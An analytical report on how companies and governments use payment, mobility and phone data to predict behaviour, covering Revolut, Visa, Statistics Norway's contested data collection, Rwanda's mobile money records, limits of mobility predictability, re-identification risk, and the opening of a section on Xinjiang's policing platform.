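| Who gets the message | Actions in group A | Actions in group B | Total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 25,000 | 100,000 | 125,000 | 0 |
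| Everybody | 40,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 | +10,000 |
| Group A only | 40,000 | 100,000 | 140,000 | +15,000 |
| Group B only | 25,000 | 95,000 | 120,000 | −5,000 |

A model that predicts who will act ranks group B first, correctly, because group B acts more often with or without the message. But if the bank can afford only 500,000 messages and sends them to group B, it gets 5,000 fewer actions across the two groups than if it had messaged group A. Its marketing staff might not notice, since 19% of the people they messaged would act, compared with 8% if they had picked group A. In other cases, the customers most likely to act are also the ones the message influences most, so both rankings pick the same people. The bank needs an experiment to find out which case applies.

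In this example, a bank that knows nothing about anyone can gain 10,000 actions by messaging everybody, which is two-thirds of the best possible gain of 15,000. Targeting can add the other 5,000, but it requires a lot of data. If the bank tested the message on 10,000 people from group B and compared them with 10,000 others, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.19 × 0.81 ÷ 10,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.56 percentage points. The true effect is only 1 point, so the bank could easily miss it even with 20,000 people in the trial.

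### Revolut's test on abandoned credit applications

Revolut's researchers tested PRAGMA on uplift with customers who had abandoned a credit application. The task was to choose the messaging strategy most likely to bring each customer back. The researchers fed PRAGMA's summaries into a meta-learner, which estimates uplift from ordinary predictions. The simplest kind trains one model on people who got a message and another on people who did not, then subtracts the second model's prediction from the first's. The bank's baseline used the same meta-learner with different inputs.

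To score such a model, analysts rank people by predicted uplift and plot how many extra actions come from messaging the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. A better ranking gives a larger area under this curve. If the share of people messaged runs from 0 to 1, the area in the example above is 10,000 for a perfect ranking, 5,000 for a random order and zero for the ranking by likelihood to act.

PRAGMA's area was 163.7% larger than the baseline's. Only the inputs differed, so this is decent evidence that detailed histories contain information about who responds to which message. The size of the gain is hard to interpret without knowing the baseline's area. In the example, an increase from 1,000 to 2,637 would also be a 163.7% gain, but the ranking would still be worse than a random order.

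A second measure, SNIPS, rose by only 10.8%. It estimates the average outcome if the bank had followed the model's choices, using past cases in which a customer happened to get the message the model would have chosen. It gives more weight to cases in which the customer was less likely to get that message. If the response rate was 10% under the baseline's choices, a 10.8% gain would raise it to about 11.1%.

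Both measures depend on how Revolut assigned the messages, and Ostroukhov and colleagues do not state whether it did so at random. They also do not state whether sending nothing was an option, so the test may show which message works best but not how much any message achieves. They used past data and did not report a live trial. The customers had already shown that they wanted credit, so getting them to finish an application is a narrow commercial success and weak evidence about changing political views or votes, which other researchers have tested directly.

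Ant International did run a live trial, but of fraud detection. From August 3 to October 14, 2026, it randomly assigned card payments to three fraud models and let each one trigger action on the riskiest 0.5%. With the new model, the share of payment value that customers later recovered through disputes was 28% lower than with an older tree model. This is much stronger evidence of a real effect than Revolut's test, but Ant achieved the reduction by intervening in payments, which requires no persuasion.

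### Visa's predictions of the next purchase

Visa processes more than 300 billion transactions a year between over 4 billion payment accounts or cards and 150 million merchants. Its researchers have published absolute scores for how well their models predict what cardholders will do next. These models predict the next transaction from the earlier ones, whereas PRAGMA fills gaps in a payment history.

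The model in *TransactionGPT* (2025) uses histories of 8 or 16 transactions. One transformer handles features that Visa's engineers designed for fraud detection, another handles basic fields such as the amount and merchant, and a third handles the sequence of transactions. The best version picked the correct next merchant from three million about 33% of the time, and the correct merchant category from some 800 about 50% of the time.

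Some of this is habit, since many people keep buying from the same shops. A test on restaurants partly controlled for that by leaving out histories in which one restaurant accounted for more than 80% of the visits. The model picked the exact restaurant, out of 500,000, 14.2% of the time. A standard recommendation method from 2018 was right 11.9% of the time, so the newer design added little. The model had no location data, but the restaurant it predicted was in the right city 42% of the time and in the right state 84% of the time. It had apparently learned which restaurants share customers, and such restaurants tend to be near one another.

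Visa's researchers argue that this test reflects collective patterns and does not compromise individual privacy, because the data contained no personal identifiers. The model does not reveal who a cardholder is, but a company that knows whose card it is can use it to guess where that person will eat next, even though locations were left out.

Long histories helped less with detecting abnormal payments. On an undisclosed measure, a model that used only the current transaction and the engineered features beat Visa's production system by 7.7%. Adding earlier transactions with a simple design beat it by 7.3%. The gain reached 22.5% only after the team redesigned how the parts of the model fit together. Without the engineered features, the simpler versions did far worse than the production system.

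*TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a second Visa model, trained on six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. The model also predicts the network's own signals, such as whether a bank will decline a payment. It predicted the next merchant correctly 14.2% of the time, the city 18.9% and the category 43.4%. The two teams used different data and different lists of merchants, so its lower merchant score does not show that it is the weaker model. Yeh and colleagues report that it was 111% better than the production system at detecting abnormal behavior, again on an undisclosed measure, and that its summaries improved a merchant recommendation system by 104% on average. These were offline tests, and Visa was still working toward full deployment.

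Both Visa models improved as the researchers added training data, whereas the Dutch births model had almost stopped improving by 100,000 cases. A likely reason is that a payment model needs examples of each of millions of merchants, while the births model predicts a single yes-or-no outcome. If so, people who withheld their records would weaken a payment network's model more than a births model.

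Mastercard has disclosed less. *Meet Mastercard's new generative AI model* (Flinter, 2026) announced in March 2026 that the company was training a foundation model on billions of transactions with personal data removed. Mastercard plans to train it on hundreds of billions and to add fraud, merchant location and loyalty program data. It wants to use the model for security, personalization and rewards programs. Flinter, an engineer at the company, writes that the model is better at recognizing rare but legitimate purchases, such as a wedding ring, but gives no accuracy figures.

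### Inferring age and marriage from anonymized cards

Payment data can also indicate a cardholder's personal characteristics, such as age and marital status. *You are how you pay* (Mäder, Jüttner and Gatica-Perez, 2026) tested this with data from the Swiss National Bank, which wants to know how different groups pay without running expensive surveys. The study started with 2,098 people who had kept a payment diary for a week in 2020 and told interviewers their age, marital status, income and other details. For example, older people used more cash, and married people spent more in shops and at gas stations.

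The researchers trained models to predict each person's group from the diary, using balanced samples so that random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 82% of the time about whether someone was under 25, 71% about whether they were 65 or older, 66% about whether they were married and 64% about their sex. With only the information that card records would contain, accuracy fell to 72% for being under 25, 65% for being 65 or older and 62% for being married.

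Those figures overstate how useful the guesses are for picking out individuals. Suppose the model correctly classifies 72% of people under 25 and 72% of everyone else, and one person in ten is under 25. Among 1,000 people, it would correctly flag 72 as under 25 and wrongly flag 252, so only 22% of those flagged would be under 25.

Mäder and colleagues then applied the models to 111 million payments made with 10.8 million anonymized cards over four weeks. The data came from two companies that together process about 90% of Swiss card and mobile payments. To check the results, the researchers assigned each card to the postal code where it was used most often and compared the models' estimates for 402 postal codes with official population figures. The correlation was 0.66 for the share of married people, 0.39 for people 65 or older and −0.18 for people under 25.

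Some social groups can therefore be inferred from anonymized card data, but only roughly. People under 25 were the easiest group to identify in the diaries but the hardest in the card data. Young people may live with their parents and shop near their university, which would make the comparison by postal code unreliable, or the model may not work for them on card data. The researchers could not tell which, because they did not know who the cardholders were.

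The researchers stress that they studied groups and did not identify individuals. But their method guesses the group for each card before adding up the results, and a company with similar data could keep the individual guesses. About 2,000 people volunteered their personal details, which let the researchers estimate the same details for the holders of over ten million cards. Protecting the volunteers' answers with differential privacy would not have prevented these estimates.

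The models were 7 percentage points less accurate on average when restricted to what card records would show, partly because those records leave out cash. Cash made up 45% of the payments in the 2020 diaries, down from 71% in 2017.

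## Norway and Rwanda: governments that sought nationwide payment records

Statistics Norway (SSB), the national statistics office, wanted a permanent supply of payment records that it could link to households, whereas the Swiss researchers had four weeks of card payments and did not know who held the cards. In Rwanda, the central bank and the statistics office are working with researchers to merge the whole country's mobile money and bank transactions. The Norwegian and Rwandan projects were designed to produce economic statistics, not to influence behavior.

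### What Statistics Norway ordered

SSB had sought such data since 2017, according to *A new approach*, the agency's own account of the case. In 2022 it ordered the country's main grocery groups, Coop, Bunnpris, Rema 1000 and NorgesGruppen, to hand over their receipts. It also ordered Nets, which processed 80% of transactions, to hand over card payment data, IceNews reported.

A receipt lists every item but does not name the buyer. A computer can match it to a debit card record, which lacks the items but contains the cardholder's account number, because both include the shop, the time and the total. SSB can then find the account's owner in tax authority data and the owner's household in its own registers. In tests with data from 2016 and 2018, the agency could connect about 70% of receipts to a cardholder, according to SSB's *Høring av forslag til forskrift om opplysningsplikt for transaksjonsdata*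 (2026), a consultation paper on a later version of the plan.

The agency wanted to know what different kinds of households buy and eat. It currently relies on a survey that EU rules require at least every five years, in which participants record their spending in a diary. Many people decline to take part, and participants forget some purchases. Groceries are the biggest problem because they made up about 40% of the purchases in the 2022 survey but over 70% of the items. The diet statistics come from sales at about 170 shops and give only national averages. Linked receipts would let SSB break down both sets of figures by household type, and participants in the 2030 survey would have much less to write down.

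Norwegian banks often judge mortgage applicants against a standard household budget based on the consumption statistics, and the health directorate uses the diet statistics for its dietary advice. The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet, 2026) supports collecting the data because surveys can miss vulnerable households. It notes that the prices of cheap goods rose faster than those of other goods, and that this took time to detect. Such delays can leave people in debt settlements with too low a living allowance.

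SSB's claim that transaction data have no bias from non-response is too strong. Its plan covers only debit payments through BankAxept, the national card system, and leaves out Visa and Mastercard. Shoppers who pay in other ways may differ from those who use BankAxept. The receipts include purchases made by any method, so this bias would affect the breakdown by household more than the national totals.

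### Why the data protection authority stopped it

Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, banned the plan on April 26, 2023. Its *Høringsuttalelse* (2026), a response to the later proposal, restates the reasons. The authority considered the collection a disproportionate intrusion into privacy and held that an order from SSB was not a clear, precise and predictable enough legal basis under data protection law. Customers of a private company have less reason to expect the state to collect their records than people who give information to a public office.

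Stø, the bank-owned company that runs BankAxept, opposed the plan and gives the fullest account of the authority's thinking. Stø (2026) quotes Datatilsynet's director, Line Coll, as saying that the intrusion has already happened once the state collects the data, even if the purpose is anonymous statistics. According to Stø, the authority also believed that there is a limit to what the state may process about individuals, even for a good purpose. SSB withdrew its order for the card payment data on May 31, 2023.

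Sæbø and Dimakos (2023) write in *Use of new data sources* that Statistics Norway disagreed with the ban but had begun talks with the authority about other methods.

### The 2026 proposal

In April 2026, SSB proposed a regulation to replace the individual orders. Banks would send SSB every BankAxept payment after a delay. SSB would keep a random sample of up to 10%, plus payments by survey participants who had consented, and delete the rest. The grocery chains would send their receipts only after that, and SSB would draw a sample of up to 10% of those too. It would then match the two samples by time, place and amount.

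The agency would also keep account numbers separate from lists of purchases. One automated process would replace each account number with a description of the household, while another would replace item names with product groups or nutrients. A third would join the results and add them up before any statistician saw them. For receipts outside the sample, SSB would keep the items, date, municipality, chain and payment method, but delete the information that shows which items someone bought together.

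About five million cardholders make 1.5 billion BankAxept payments a year, 49% of them for groceries, according to Stø. At the highest sampling rates, the average cardholder's yearly figures would be roughly these:

| | 2022 plan | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Payments SSB receives | 300 | 300 |
| Payments SSB keeps | 300 | 30 |
| Grocery payments SSB links to a receipt | Most of 147 | 1 or 2 |

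The last number is so small because a purchase must be in both samples to be linked, and the chance of that is 10% × 10% = 1%. SSB would still get up to seven million linked purchases a year nationwide, which is plenty for averages by household type. But one or two shopping trips would reveal very little about a person's habits, so the data would be nearly useless for predicting what individuals do.

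Datatilsynet accepted that a regulation could authorize this version, partly because the public can comment on a regulation before SSB adopts it. The authority wrote that SSB had now taken the data-reduction measures that were possible and relevant. But it warned that information about a household is often information about an individual, because nearly 40% of Norwegian households consist of one person. It also asked whether the state should collect such data at all.

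Stø objected to the first row of the table, which is the same under both plans. It wanted the banks or their processor to draw the sample, so that SSB would never receive the other 90%. SSB argues that this would cause practical and quality problems, while Stø says the companies could do it precisely and cheaply. Datatilsynet found the dispute hard to judge. Stø has a commercial interest, since it fears privacy-minded customers will switch to cards the rule does not cover, but its argument does not depend on that. If a 10% sample is enough for the statistics, SSB would receive everything only because it prefers to do the sampling itself.

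The grocery chains were less worried. NorgesGruppen's *Høringsuttalelse* (2026) supports handing over the receipts, as long as the duty excludes pharmacies and SSB keeps commercially sensitive information confidential. The draft proposed a starting date of August 1, 2026, with data going back to January 1. It was still a proposal when the consultation closed in June.

### Rwanda's mobile money records

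Rwanda has a greater need for payment data than Norway. Many low-income countries have no quarterly national accounts or regular household budget surveys, and official statistics miss many of the businesses where much of their trade happens. But 86% of Rwandans use mobile money, which lets people send and receive payments by phone without a bank account. *Harnessing mobile money data to modernise economic measurement in Rwanda* (Aiken, Irafasha and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to merge the transactions of every mobile money provider and bank. The merged data would allow frequent estimates of income and consumption, including in the informal economy.

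By October 2025, the central bank had given the team records of all mobile money transfers for one month, more than 258 million transfers from 5.06 million senders, or about 51 each. Rwanda had about 13 million people in its 2022 census, so the 86% presumably refers to adults, not all of whom send money every month. For banks, the team had only monthly totals and was still discussing access to individual transactions. Without these, it often could not tell whether a transfer between a phone and a bank account was a wage, a purchase or someone moving their own money.

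The team also has to work out which payments are purchases. Many small traders take payments through ordinary personal accounts, and transfers between such accounts make up 41% of all transfers and 16% of the total value. The researchers therefore trained models on 500 registered merchants and 500 ordinary subscribers to recognize the payment patterns of a business, such as receiving money from many people. They then used the best model to estimate how likely other subscribers were to be informal merchants.

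The results did not split into two clear groups, so any cutoff between shoppers and traders is still arbitrary. The training data also included the 500 ordinary subscribers as examples of non-merchants, but some of them were probably informal merchants, whom the model is supposed to find. The team plans to survey users to check its guesses and to use other surveys to adjust for cash. It could not yet estimate consumption reliably from the data.

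Aiken and colleagues name only one safeguard, anonymization. They do not propose limiting the data to a sample, setting a deletion deadline or banning other uses. They may add some of these later, since the project is at an early stage, but they want a continuously updated panel that follows accounts over time. The Norwegian proposal avoids keeping such histories for anyone who has not consented.

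### Persons, possession or later uses

Adding noise to SSB's published tables would not have satisfied Datatilsynet, because its director saw the harm in collecting the data. Norwegian law already forbids SSB to publish figures that reveal information about an individual, so a dispute only about identifying people in published statistics would have been easy to settle.

The authority was concerned mainly about the state possessing the records. On this view, the state intrudes on a person by holding their purchase history, even if no employee ever looks at it. SSB concedes much of this argument. In its consultation paper, it calls collecting the whole population's debit payments "svært inngripende" (very intrusive). It accepts that where people pay can reveal their religion, politics, health, union membership or sex life, and that shoppers do not know that it would use their records.

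Forbrukerrådet replies that banks and grocery chains already hold the data, and that the chains use it to send personalized offers to loyalty program members. This is a fair point, since the companies use purchase records to influence shoppers and SSB would not. Unlike SSB, though, a supermarket cannot link purchases to tax and education registers. Shoppers can also decline to join a loyalty program, but they could avoid SSB's collection only by changing how they pay.

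A separate objection, about later uses, applies even if the present purpose is harmless. A record of what everyone buys would also be useful to tax inspectors, police and welfare offices. Once the state has built the system, each new use takes little extra work, and the main obstacle is a legal rule that a later government can change. The Norwegian Bar Association (Advokatforeningen, 2026) argues that SSB paid too little attention to this risk and to the risks of misuse and cyberattack. It wants the regulation to say explicitly that nobody may use or link the data for anything beyond the stated statistics.

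SSB says it never uses personal data collected for statistics for any other purpose. This commitment is a real protection, and none of the critics gives an example of the agency breaking it. But restrictions on existing data can change. medConfidential reports that this happened with the English pandemic records used to train Foresight.

In Rwanda, Aiken and colleagues suggest further uses for the payment records. Tax authorities could choose better audit targets by comparing merchants' payments with the revenue they report for value-added tax. This proposal concerns businesses, not shoppers, but auditors would need to know which businesses to visit, so someone would have to undo the anonymization. The team also hopes to trace daily commuting, although the data it has received contain no locations. Finally, it suggests running randomized policy experiments and following both groups through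 their payments. This would measure how a subsidy or tax changes spending, which is the closest either project comes to influencing behavior.

Häring (2023), in *Norway's government prevented from recording individual citizens' food purchases*, calls the ban a setback for people who want governments to improve citizens' behavior by recording and manipulating their purchases. Nothing in SSB's proposal supports this reading. The agency wanted tables for policymakers and had no plan to contact, reward or punish shoppers. Advokatforeningen raises a more plausible concern, that people might avoid certain shops or products if they know the state receives records of their transactions. It offers no evidence of how many would, but people might do so even if SSB never misused the data.

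What a later government could do depends on what SSB keeps. Under the 2022 plan, it could have inherited years of purchases linked to most households, the kind of history used to train Revolut's models. Under the 2026 proposal, it would inherit few linked purchases and could not recover deleted ones, but it would also inherit a system that delivers every BankAxept payment to the state. SSB itself issues the regulation that sets the 10% limit, and the draft gives only the letters f and d for the reporting delay and the deletion deadline. Raising the limit would expose only future purchases, but the banks would not have to send any additional data. If the banks drew the sample, as Stø suggests, a government that wanted the other 90% would first have to order them to send it.

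## Mobile phone records: forecasting where people go

Statistics Norway needed a legal order to obtain payment records, but mobile operators collect location records as part of running their networks. In 2010 Chaoming Song and colleagues at Northeastern University used logs of which tower carried each call to calculate how predictable people's movements are. Their answer, 93%, became the best-known number in the field. The team calculated it without predicting anyone's location, which makes it easy to misread.

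### Where the 93% comes from

The team had three months of billing records from about 10 million customers. They picked 50,000 who had used more than two towers and called at least once every two hours on average. Each tower covered about 3 square kilometers. They split the three months into hours and recorded each person's tower for every hour, so a day became a string of symbols such as home, home, office, office, home.

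The strings had large gaps because a typical person made no calls in about 70% of the hours. The researchers estimated what complete records would have shown, checked the method on 100 people whose locations were recorded every hour, and dropped the 5,000 people with the most gaps.

They then calculated the entropy of each string, which measures how uncertain the next symbol is given all the earlier ones. They estimated it with a compression algorithm, as *The impact of human mobility data scales and processing on movement predictability* explains. Such algorithms shorten a sequence by finding repeated stretches, so the record of a repetitive life compresses well and has low entropy. An entropy of S bits is equivalent to a choice among 2^S equally likely places. If a typical person had moved at random among the towers they used, the entropy would have been about 6 bits, or 64 places. The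 actual figure was about 0.8 bits, or 1.74 places.

The last step uses Fano's inequality, a result from information theory that turns entropy into a limit on correct guesses:

S = −Πmax × log₂(Πmax) − (1 − Πmax) × log₂(1 − Πmax) + (1 − Πmax) × log₂(N − 1)

S is the person's entropy, N is the number of different places they visited, and Πmax is the largest share of hours that any method could predict correctly. The first two terms measure the uncertainty about whether the best guess is right, and the third measures the uncertainty about where the person is when the guess is wrong. With N = 64 and Πmax = 0.93, the right side is 0.37 + 0.07 × 5.98, or 0.78, which is close to the typical entropy.

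The result is an upper bound because the third term treats the other N − 1 places as equally likely, which is the most uncertainty a wrong guess can leave. People spend their remaining hours mostly in a few places, so each wrong guess leaves less uncertainty, and the same entropy requires more wrong guesses. True predictability is therefore below Πmax.

The closest result to an actual forecasting accuracy came from a simple rule that picks the tower each person used most at a given hour of the week. It matched the tower the person actually used about 70% of the time overall and 90% at night, but the researchers tested the rule on the same records they used to create it.

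### Staying put and moving on

Forecasting where someone will be in an hour requires predicting both how long they will stay where they are and where they will go next. *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility* (Ikanovic and Mollgaard, 2016) separates these two tasks, using location data from 604 participants in a Copenhagen study, most of them students. With hourly steps and areas about as large as Song's, the upper bound on predictability was 95.5%, but predicting that nobody would move was right 88.3% of the time.

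They then removed the time people spent staying in one place and kept only the order of the places each person visited. The upper bound on prediction accuracy fell to 71.1%. A simple model that predicted whichever place had most often followed the current one was right 39.8% of the time.

Cuttone, Lehmann and González (2016) found much the same in *Understanding Predictability and Exploration in Human Mobility*, using 454 students from the same study:

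| Study | What the model must predict | Accuracy of a simple method | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Tower in a given hour | About 70% | 93% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | 1.7 km square in the next hour | 88% | 95.5% |
| Cuttone and colleagues | 50 m square in the next 15 minutes | About 70% | 95% |
| Ikanovic and Mollgaard | Next place | 40% | 71% |
| Cuttone and colleagues | Next place | About 40% | 68% |

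More data about each person helped only a little. Cuttone and colleagues added the time of day, calls, text messages and nearby Bluetooth devices, and accuracy on the next place stayed below 45%. The main obstacle was that 20% to 25% of moves were to places the person had never been before. A model that chooses from a person's past places gets all of those wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 75% to 80%. The students found about four new places a week throughout the year, and they visited about 70% of their places only once. When the best model for predicting whether the next stop would be new predicted a new place, it was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% to 25% for random guesses.

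The two studies share a dataset, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate datasets would be. Cuttone and colleagues caution that students change classrooms all week and may visit new places more often than older people do. Office workers are probably easier to predict than students.

The hourly forecasts can still help a burglar, or a police force looking for someone, by predicting that a person will probably be at home in an hour. An advertiser who wants to reach people before they choose a restaurant needs to know where they will go next, and forecasts of that are much less accurate.

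### How firm the limit is

In a much larger test, models appeared to reach the limit, but on an easy task. In *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, Lu, Wetter and colleagues (2013) used the call records of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and calculated a maximum predictability of 88%. Their models, which predict from a person's most recent locations, were right 87% of the time for trajectories classed as stationary and 95% for the others. According to Cuttone and colleagues, the models only predicted the prefecture, an area like a county, where a person would be at the end of the day. This is easy to predict because most people end the day at home. Such predictions could still help a health ministry estimate how many people will spend the night in each region.

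The 95% accuracy also exceeds the supposed maximum of 88%. *Examining the Limits of Predictability of Human Mobility* notes that accuracy should never exceed a true upper bound. The two figures may be compatible, because 88% describes the whole population and some people are more predictable than others. Still, critics have found reasons to doubt the bound itself, some suggesting that it is too high and others that it is too low.

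Smith, Wieser and colleagues, in *A Refined Limit on the Predictability of Human Mobility*, consider the bound too high. Fano's formula counts every place a person has visited as a possible next location, including places they could not reach in time. According to Cuttone and colleagues, counting only reachable places lowers the bound to between 81% and 85%. Kulkarni, Mahalunkar and colleagues (2018) object in *On the Inability of Markov Models to Capture Criticality in Human Mobility* that the calculation assumes a person's next move depends only on recent moves. If it also depends on older habits, a model that uses a longer history might exceed the bound.

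The true limit can't be observed in real data, so Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *BER-PEF*, scramble the data step by step to compare methods of estimating it. A good estimate should fall as the data become less regular and stay within a range set partly by what real models achieve. On four datasets, several methods that estimate the smallest possible error directly did better than older methods. The 93% is best read as one method's result for frequent callers, large areas and hourly steps.

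### Mobility foundation models

Newer models learn from many people at once and can apply what they learn in one city to another. *Breaking Data Silos* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes MoveGCL, a foundation model trained on the movements of more than 800,000 people in six American cities. The model represents each location by its position, its popularity and the kinds of businesses there, so it can compare a shopping street in Seattle with one in Atlanta.

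MoveGCL was designed for organizations that cannot share their records. Suppose a company in Atlanta has trained the model and a company in Seattle wants to extend it. The Seattle company receives the model but not the Atlanta company's records. It uses a frozen copy of the model to generate artificial trips around Atlanta, then trains the model on a mix of these and real trips around Seattle. This way, the model learns Seattle's travel patterns while retaining Atlanta's.

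MoveGCL's first guess about a person's next location was right 16% of the time in Los Angeles, its lowest score, and 32% in Seattle, its highest. Its average was 24%, a modest gain over the 15% for a much simpler Markov model, which predicts from the current location alone. MoveGCL beat the best rival method by only one to three percentage points in five cities and lost narrowly in Chicago.

When Yuan and colleagues trained a model on all the cities' records pooled together, it was no more accurate than the one trained without pooling them. Laws or contracts that keep each company's records in-house would therefore not have made the unpooled model worse. Companies can combine what they know about a population by passing around a model, without sharing the records themselves.

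*Towards Efficient and Evidence-grounded Mobility Prediction with LLM-Driven Agent* (2026) instead uses a language-model agent that consults past records when it makes a prediction. One of its three test datasets covers Shanghai for eight days in April 2016. Public benchmarks of this kind are small and old, so results on them may be a poor guide to what a phone company could do with years of current records.

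### What the models memorize

A model can also reveal the trips of people in its training data. Yuan and colleagues tested MoveGCL for this and found little sign of it. Fewer than 5% of the trips it generated matched a real trip at more than half of the points. An attacker who used the generated trips to guess whether a person's data had been in the training set was right about half the time, no better than chance.

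*Secrets Everywhere* (Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck, 2026), an audit published in August, tested more directly for memorization and found it widespread in other models. The researchers trained seven ordinary prediction models on phone data from Shanghai, Shenzhen and a Japanese urban area. They compared each three-day trajectory in the training data with unseen ones that had a similar pattern of movement but different locations. If a model had learned only general habits, about 10% of the training trajectories should have ranked in the most likely tenth of their comparison groups. For a simple neural network, the share was 22% in Shanghai, 67% in Shenzhen and 89% in Japan.

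Some of this preference may reflect busy places such as train stations, which any good model should learn. But the auditors also tried to extract trajectories by giving a model the first 6 to 24 hours of one and counting how many attempts it took to recover the rest. More strongly memorized trajectories generally took fewer attempts, although the link was weaker on some datasets. In Shenzhen, people with regular routines were the most exposed.

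These findings may not apply to foundation models. The auditors trained each model on only 2,000 trajectories, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands may memorize less about each person. But MoveGCL's own check for memorization covered only generated trips, so it could have missed memorization that the auditors' test would detect.

The audit again shows how much accuracy depends on the data. In Shenzhen, the best model was right 92.7% of the time and a simple Markov model 91.3%. In Japan, the Markov model beat every neural network but was right 22.5% of the time. The Chinese data came from phone towers and the Japanese data from GPS. The audit used half-hour steps and filled gaps at night and during working hours with each person's presumed home or workplace, which makes any trajectory more regular.

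Reducing memorization would benefit the people in the training data, but it would not necessarily make the forecasts less accurate. In the audit, stronger memorization was associated with lower accuracy on similar people the model had not seen.

### Who is missing from phone data

Errors about individuals can cancel out in a total, but a bias in the data does not. den Nijs, Omodei and Sekara (2025) measured such a bias in *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon*, using smartphone locations from ten large American cities in April 2019. In New York, 20% of the people produced about 60% of the data. The people who produced the most data were also not typical residents. The top 10% made far fewer trips in Manhattan and many more in Staten Island than the people who produced the least.

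Neighborhoods with more poor or Black residents tended to produce less data. In New York, a high poverty rate and a high share of Black residents were each associated with up to about 13% fewer data points than in the median neighborhood. The reduction associated with the share of Black residents reached 16% in Los Angeles but only 1% in San Jose. When a model of the bias was trained on nine cities and tested on the tenth, it did considerably worse in half the cases, so analysts cannot simply apply one national correction. Analysts also often discard people with few data points, which probably removes more residents of poor neighborhoods.

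### Forecasting an epidemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used phone data to forecast infections across whole cities. The best-known model, which Serina Chang of Stanford and her colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, covered ten American metropolitan areas with 98 million residents. The data company SafeGraph supplied estimates of how many people from each neighborhood visited each restaurant, gym, shop or other venue every hour. The team also had the venues' floor areas and typical visit lengths, and did not need to follow any individual between places.

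The model divided each neighborhood's residents into four groups: still able to catch the virus, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, and recovered or dead. Infections at a venue depended on how many infectious people visited, how crowded it was and how long people stayed. For each metropolitan area, the model had only three adjustable numbers: the transmission rate at venues, the transmission rate elsewhere in a neighborhood, and the share of people infected at the start. Changes in movement had to account for the remaining variation in infections.

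Even with so few adjustable numbers, the model closely matched the daily case counts of spring 2020. When fitted only to cases up to mid-April, it also predicted the following weeks better than models without the detailed visit data, which is good evidence that movement data helped forecast the total. But the researchers fitted the model to confirmed cases and assumed that one infection in ten was confirmed. If testing expanded during those weeks, some of the apparent change in infections would have come from the extra testing.

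The team then simulated limits on how full venues could be. In Chicago, capping each venue at 20% of its maximum occupancy prevented more than 80% of the new infections expected under full reopening but eliminated only 42% of visits. Infections fell more than visits because infections in the model rise roughly with the square of the number of visitors. When the number of visitors doubles, each one encounters twice as many infectious people. Suppose a restaurant has 100 visitors in one peak hour and 20 in each of eight quiet hours. A cap of 20 visitors at a time reduces visits from 260 to 180, or by 31%, and infections by 73%.

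The 80% is a prediction, since no government tested the cap in an experiment. People turned away from a restaurant might have met at home instead. The model also predicted more infections in poor neighborhoods, partly because their residents reduced their movements less and visited more crowded venues. Den Nijs and colleagues found, in a different dataset, that these kinds of neighborhoods produce less phone data.

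It is hard to show that governments acted on such forecasts. Many had already limited occupancy before Chang's team released its results. Texas, for example, let restaurants reopen at 25% of capacity on May 1, 2020. Members of the team later worked with University of Virginia researchers on a tool that let Virginia's health department compare reopening plans. Officials evidently wanted such forecasts, but this does not prove that they changed any rule because of one. Where governments limited occupancy, they changed behavior through legal orders.

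### Google's mobility reports

From April 2020 until October 2022, Google published Community Mobility Reports, which compared visits to places such as shops, parks and workplaces with a baseline from January and early February 2020. The data came from users who had turned on Location History. Google added random noise to the counts to limit what anyone could learn about one user while still showing what the population did, and it left out figures for places with too little data.

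The first report for Italy showed that visits to shops, restaurants and similar places had fallen by 94% by late March. Noise has almost no effect on a figure like that. Suppose it typically changes a count by 13 people. If the number of visitors to a city's shops falls from 50,000 to 30,000, the published drop will be within about 0.03 percentage points of the true 40%. In a village where the number falls from 50 to 30, the typical error would be about 30 points, making the figure useless.

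The reports described recent behavior and did not forecast anything, but researchers could feed them into epidemic models. A health ministry could also use them to see whether a stay-at-home order was working.

### Why four points identify most people

Removing names from location records does little to protect the people in them. In a 2013 study of 1.5 million phone users, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four points, each giving the hour and the cell tower used, were enough to single out 95% of people. An attacker could get these points from a few social media posts or from having met the person, then find the only matching trace and see everywhere else that person went.

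A rough calculation shows why so few points are enough. Suppose one person in 100 was near the same tower as you at a given hour. If people moved independently, one in 100 million would match you at four such points, and a dataset of 1.5 million people would contain about 0.015 other matches on average. Families and colleagues go to the same places, so real movements are not independent and some people remain hard to single out.

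The share varies with the data. In Shenzhen, four points identified nearly 75% of frequent callers, according to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*. Larger datasets reduce the risk of re-identification less than one might expect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* gives a lower bound of 22%, while the UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts 5%. In de Montjoye's data, making the times or places ten times coarser reduced the share of unique traces by only about a fifth.

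Fully solving this problem would not prevent forecasts of crowds. A trace can be used to identify someone because it links the places that person visited, but forecasting a crowd does not require that link. Chang's team used hourly visitor counts, and Google published only changes in totals. An organization could delete every individual trace, keep such counts, and still forecast which stations or squares will be full.

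Opting out does little to prevent this, since a random sample is enough to estimate a total. If 10,000 people gather in a square and a random 10% carry phones that share their location, an analyst who knows that percentage can typically estimate the size of the crowd to within about 3%.

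## Xinjiang: a policing platform that joins data on a whole population

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, a region of northwestern China. By 2017 the police there were running the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined records about residents and sent officers lists of people to investigate. The platform supported a campaign in which the authorities held up to a million people in camps, according to estimates that Human Rights Watch considered credible in its 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*.

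### What the platform joined

Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officers used with the platform and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The researchers could not log in to it. They saw the app's forms and instructions, but no residents' records and little of how the central system worked.

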